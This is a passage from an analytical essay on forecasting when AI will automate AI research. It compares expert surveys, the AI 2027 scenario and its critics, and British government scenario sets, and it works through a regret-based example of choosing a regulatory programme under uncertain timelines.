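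Field and colleagues say they don't claim to measure consensus. One person developed the themes, and the AI model Claude sorted the answers into categories for the charts, so the counts depend on that sorting. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve AI with advanced research skills for internal use, but in the main results only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep it internal. The study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

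### Who answers, and when

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, about 86% of whom didn't take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. People who take the subject seriously are more likely to write about it and accept an interview. The researchers tried to counter this bias by recruiting critics and by asking participants to suggest people who disagreed with them.

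A survey that left out people at AI companies would still be biased. Participants pointed out that people who believe in rapid progress tend to join these companies, which also gain from bold claims. But participants also said that talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a career at a university, and company staff see systems that outsiders don't. Reporting each group's results separately is more informative than averaging them. The choice of experts can affect the results a lot, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty.

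Survey answers also go out of date. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still had to treat the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The interviews and the METR pilot date from 2025, and even LEAP's spring round came before METR's measurement at Anthropic, which moved Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher by about three years. Asking the same people again partly helps. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.4, so some expert opinion changes more slowly than the most closely watched timelines.

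A large sample doesn't protect against shared errors. If $n$ forecasters have equally large errors and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred forecasters are worth about two, and so are 2,778. Forecasters who follow the same benchmarks and read the same essays probably do make similar errors. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, which tracks published forecasts, everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, while nearly everyone who did so in 2025 had moved it later.

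It isn't necessarily a fault when forecasts move together, because good forecasters should all respond to strong new evidence. But people can also disagree about what the same evidence means. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts discussed AI's growing role in research at AI companies. Some observers see this growing role as a sign that full automation is coming, and others see it as an extension of ordinary software tools. More data of the same kind may not settle this disagreement, but it might help to ask each side in advance what it would conclude from a particular result.

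Before the results of a randomised trial on whether language models help novices with laboratory work, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts to predict the outcome and record how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their risk forecasts converged after they saw both the results and one another's answers, so the convergence might partly reflect deference to the group. A similar exercise on AI research could ask participants for AGI dates conditional on the progress multiplier METR next measures, then show them the measurement before showing them anyone else's forecast.

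## Using several scenarios instead of one

A minister or a company can learn very little from a median date about the years leading up to it, but scenarios can describe those years. Some authors write one very detailed scenario, as in AI 2027, while others write several shorter, contrasting ones. Using several can show how much a plan depends on automated AI research, but only if that research goes differently in different scenarios.

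### What one detailed path can do

An author who gives every event a date has to make the events consistent with each other. To put superintelligence nine months after the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland had to estimate how many years of human research lay between them and how much faster AI would do that research. Critics could then examine each estimate, whereas a forecast of just "late 2027" would have given them much less to examine.

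A detailed scenario includes predictions that can be checked early. AI 2027 made predictions about benchmarks and revenue in 2025, which its authors could then grade. The detail also shows what a date would mean in practice. If superintelligence follows the automation of coding by nine months, a law that takes two years to pass must be started at least 15 months before AI takes over coding to pass before superintelligence arrives.

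In its reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project compares its scenario to military wargames about an invasion of Taiwan. Nobody can predict how such a war would go, but people who have played it through are better prepared and less easily surprised. The comparison also supports having more than one scenario, because armed forces can replay a wargame with different opening moves. The group agrees that several concrete scenarios would be even more valuable, and ran a contest to encourage people to write them. titotal responded with a scenario called "Slopworld", but said it wasn't a forecast.

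### How a detailed path can mislead

Each detail an author adds makes a story less likely, but it can also make the story easier to picture and therefore to believe. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this effect even among professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the first question covered a break for any reason.

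Readers can also mistake a scenario for a forecast, as some newspapers did when they treated 2027 as the team's predicted date. This kind of overconfidence is one reason titotal declined to offer a rival model. According to titotal, precise yearly forecasts would leave people "blindsided" when reality turned out even stranger than they had imagined.

Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can change the future they describe. Moore's law began as an observation about progress in computer chips, but chipmakers adopted it as a target because they expected to fall behind if they missed it. A popular scenario about a race to automate AI research could likewise become a target for AI companies, or it could persuade governments to slow them down. In either case, the scenario's accuracy would no longer be a clean test of the reasoning behind it.

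### Deciding with a flawed model

titotal's broader complaint was that people were basing life decisions on a model that neither theory nor evidence supported. titotal recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and warned against actions that could backfire badly if the forecast was wrong.

The AI Futures Project replies that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Lifland gives the example of law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. A student deciding whether to go implicitly assumes that AGI is far away if they ignore it because it is speculative, or that it could be near if they avoid any costly commitment because the future is uncertain. Lifland would rather start with an explicit model and adjust it by judgment than use judgment alone.

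This is a good argument for having a model, but how accurate the model must be depends on the decision. Corrections to AI 2027's time-horizon model lowered Lifland's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Suppose a company could spend $1 million on security to prevent a $10 million loss if the coder arrived by then. The spending would be worthwhile at any probability above 10%, so the error wouldn't have affected the decision. If the same protection cost $4 million, the threshold would be 40%, and the original model would have led the company to the wrong choice.

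Lifland also says that advice to prepare for "extreme uncertainty" is hard to interpret on its own. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, it would have only a 4% chance of arriving during a 40-year career. Giving even a little weight to the dates expected by people at AI companies would make that chance much higher. Both sides recommend robust plans, so much of their disagreement is about which futures a plan has to work in. The AI Futures Project thinks AI 2027 should be one of them.

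### Five British scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British government departments five futures to test their policies against. For the original set in 2023, the office identified five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, and experts voted for five of the remaining 13. The 2026 edition uses six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. It gives no probabilities, and it leaves out any intervention by the British government so that departments can test their own.

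AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios, continues in two and takes off in the fifth. In the two where it slows, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it. In the two where it continues, AI does a large proportion of the research, but shortages of compute and good data bring diminishing returns. In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, which would presumably include AI research.

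Automated research varies across the scenarios, but only together with overall capability. The two scenarios in which progress continues, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, describe it in almost the same words and differ in what happens to the economy and international relations. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable, while in Transformation Economy, AI replaces large numbers of office workers. A department can compare the two to learn about jobs, but not about the research feedback loop.

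Comparing a slow scenario with a fast one doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback loop either, because too much else changes. In one of the slow scenarios, for example, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and limits the available compute. To isolate the effect, a department would need two scenarios with the same chips, data and share of automated research, which differ only in whether each improvement makes the next come faster or improvements become steadily harder to find.

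By November, five months after publication, the fastest of the five scenarios no longer looked especially fast. The AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, much the same milestone as the one in Take-Off, would arrive before 2028. A department that had tested its plans only against the five scenarios would have missed a future this group considered about as likely as not.

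The set is also limited at the slow end, since even its lowest capability score describes AI substantially more capable than today's. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from a European think tank, covers a wider range, from a new AI winter (a long period in which progress stalls) to an intelligence explosion. The think tank chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought, so their number and spacing aren't evidence of how likely each outcome is.

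### Sets that fix automation or its date

Unlike the British set, Hyperdimensional's essay on automated research assumes that substantial automation will happen soon and varies the consequences. In one outcome, AI improves faster in familiar ways, and most people outside the companies may not notice. In the other, automation changes the nature of AI. The essay considers targeted policy action justified in both cases, so policymakers could act before knowing which will happen. But it does not cover the possibility that substantial automation is further away.

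In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario that followed AI 2027, decisive government action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this path "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list and a positive vision. Kokotajlo makes the same point in an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), and also discusses the most likely alternatives, some good and some disastrous.

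AI 2027 is named after a year when its authors thought superintelligence could plausibly arrive, while AI 2040 is named after a year to which they want to delay it. Someone who compared only the titles could wrongly conclude that the group had moved its forecast back by 13 years.

The plan also depends on the default date it assumes. One reader commented under the announcement that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will have accepted the idea of a race to superintelligence by 2028, and objected that it never considers an American government takeover of the AI companies. When the scenario came out in July 2026, a default of 2030 left some time for politicians to change their minds. By November, the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right and the reader has understood the scenario correctly, AI could be doing all the research before politicians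 are ready to act. A version of the plan with an earlier default date would show which parts still work.

### A review that separates the views on takeoff

Sarma and colleagues compare different views of automated research more directly. Some experts expect a gradual takeoff, in which AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Others expect a feedback loop that could compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside AI companies before outsiders see much of it. A third view is that bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory will persist, so superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates AI research. Two forecasters could therefore agree on when AI will automate AI research and still disagree by ten years about when superintelligence will arrive.

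The review then groups experts into broad archetypes, which hides some combinations of views. Experts in the group with the earliest dates expect automated research to shorten takeoff, while those in the group with AGI arriving between the mid-2030s and the 2040s expect a gradual takeoff. Kokotajlo's suggestion that a late takeoff might be extremely fast fits neither group. The review also calls another AI winter plausible but doesn't develop that scenario.

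Sarma and colleagues' main criticism of the field is that forecasters have too few ways to find their mistakes. Forecasters have no resolved AGI forecasts to learn from, and benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. Single teams or individuals build most of the influential models, and outsiders rarely try to reproduce them. Sarma and colleagues want funders to pay for independent replication, competing models with different structures, and teams that deliberately look for ways a forecast could fail. titotal's critique shows what such work can achieve, but this work currently depends heavily on volunteers.

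They also propose indicators that would help show which scenario is unfolding. The indicators for automated research are the share of research and engineering tasks that AI substantially automates and how much AI contributes to new research directions. Others include performance on tests of unfamiliar reasoning, whether larger training runs keep producing better models, and AI's effect on productivity statistics.

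The share of automated work could rise without research speeding up. Sarma and colleagues caution that as research gets harder, companies may need more automation just to maintain the current pace. They therefore suggest also measuring the pace of progress, for instance through effective compute.

The review recommends that forecasters revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude led in August is 26%, about half that threshold, but "leading" work may not mean the same as "substantially automating" it. The review also advises against letting indicators trigger policies automatically. AI has already passed milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as professional exams, without any dramatic change in policy, and people still disagree about what passing them means.

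### Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

Robust decision making is a method for making choices when people can't agree on probabilities or on the right model. Researchers at RAND developed much of it. Analysts start with several policies and simulate each one in many futures. They look for the conditions that make a policy fail, change the policy to deal with those failures, and test it again. They want a policy that does acceptably well across most of the futures, even if another policy would be better in the most likely one.

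One way to compare the policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy for that future. A common rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the futures considered is smallest.

For a purely illustrative example, suppose a milestone is six years away at the historical pace, and a regulator has to prepare for it. With no speed-up, it arrives in 6 years. With a steady progress multiplier of 1.7, it arrives in 3.5 years. On the compounding path, the multiplier also starts at 1.7, but AI's contribution doubles with every two years' worth of progress:

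$$m = 1 + 0.7 \times 2^{P/2}$$

The milestone then arrives in about 2.1 years.

The regulator can choose a slow programme that costs 5 units and takes four years, a standard programme that costs 25 and takes three years, or an emergency programme that costs 50 and takes one year. Each year that the preparations continue after the milestone causes 70 units of damage. In the table, the first number is the total loss and the number in parentheses is the regret.

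| Programme | No speed-up | Steady 1.7 | Compounding | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 (0) | 40 (15) | 138 (88) | 88 |
| Standard | 25 (20) | 25 (0) | 88 (38) | 38 |
| Emergency | 50 (45) | 50 (25) | 50 (0) | 45 |

The standard programme isn't ready in time on the compounding path, but its largest regret is still the smallest of the three. This result can change if the regulator leaves out a path.

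| Path left out | Largest regret, slow | Largest regret, standard | Largest regret, emergency | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 38 | 45 | Standard |
| No speed-up | 88 | 38 | 25 | Emergency |
| Steady 1.7 | 88 | 38 | 45 | Standard |
| Compounding | 15 | 20 | 45 | Slow |

A regulator who thinks compounding is too speculative to include will choose the slow programme, and one who thinks AI is obviously speeding up research already will choose the emergency programme. Each leaves out the other path, which in effect gives it a probability of zero.

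Adding an extreme path can also distort the choice. If the regulator included a future in which the milestone arrived in six months, the emergency programme would have the smallest maximum regret, however unlikely that future was. The rule does not weight paths by their probability, so someone still has to judge which ones are plausible enough to include.

Rough probabilities can help check the result. Suppose the two paths other than compounding are equally likely. The standard programme then has the lowest expected loss if the probability of compounding is between about 5% and 40%. An official who puts that probability at 10% and one who puts it at 35% could therefore agree on what to do without settling their disagreement about the feedback loop.

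The regulator might do better still with a policy that can change. It could start the standard programme, measure the multiplier after a year, and switch to the emergency programme if progress is compounding. By then, the multiplier would be about 2.4 on the compounding path and 1.7 on the steady one. The emergency programme would take another year and finish just before the milestone. Even if none of the earlier work were reusable, the total cost would be 75, and the largest regret would fall from 38 to 25.

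This depends on good measurement. METR thought the acceleration at Anthropic could easily be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and an estimate that imprecise couldn't reliably distinguish 1.7 from 2.4. If the regulator switched by mistake on the steady path, it would spend 75 units where 25 would have been enough, a regret of 50. That is more than it would risk by choosing the emergency programme at the start.

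### Actions that hold up across scenarios

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning without a formal calculation. They think governments should build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track AI progress, and forums for international coordination, no matter when those governments expect powerful AI. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if powerful AI will come soon, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense if there will be time to respond.

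One argument for acting early is that being unprepared would do much more harm than preparing too soon. The review accepts part of this argument but warns that it can justify almost any amount of precaution. Badly designed regulation can favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and these harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. In the example, lowering the cost of the emergency programme from 50 to 35 would make it the choice when all three paths are included. Its largest regret would be 30, while that of the standard programme would rise to 53.

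The review acknowledges that many of the recommended investments would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, and it advises governments to start immediately with whatever they can finish quickly. There may also be no good compromise between planning for short timelines and planning for long ones. Someone who expects AGI in three years might enter politics straight away, while someone who expects it in 30 might first spend a decade gaining expertise. Doing half of each plan could be worse than following either one, in which case the choice still depends on how likely each timeline is.

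### What people read into scenarios without probabilities

A shared set of scenarios can hide a large disagreement about how likely each one is. Two officials could both consider the three research paths plausible while one gave compounding a 2% chance and the other gave it a 50% chance. If they minimised expected loss in the example, the first would choose the slow programme and the second would choose the emergency one. They might not discover the difference until they had to agree on a budget. They could avoid this by writing down their own probabilities before discussing policies, even if the published scenarios did not include any.

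Readers may also assign probabilities that the authors never intended. In the Government Office for Science's set, Take-Off has a 20% chance if all five scenarios are equally likely, but a 33% chance if the three rates of progress are equally likely. The office endorses neither figure, and they differ only because of how it divided possible futures into scenarios.

The middle scenario in a set can seem the most reasonable simply because those on either side are more extreme. Augmented Growth, the middle of the five British scenarios, combines an economic boom with stable employment and mostly secure AI. The office added it in 2026 to balance risks with opportunities, which is a sensible reason to include it but doesn't make it more likely.

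The steady path in the regulator's example also looks more plausible than it should, because its date lies between the other two. It requires AI to keep improving for three and a half years without becoming any more useful to AI researchers. That could happen if a shortage of compute for experiments cancelled out each gain in ability. A forecaster who chooses this path should have evidence for something like that, rather than choosing it because its date is in the middle.
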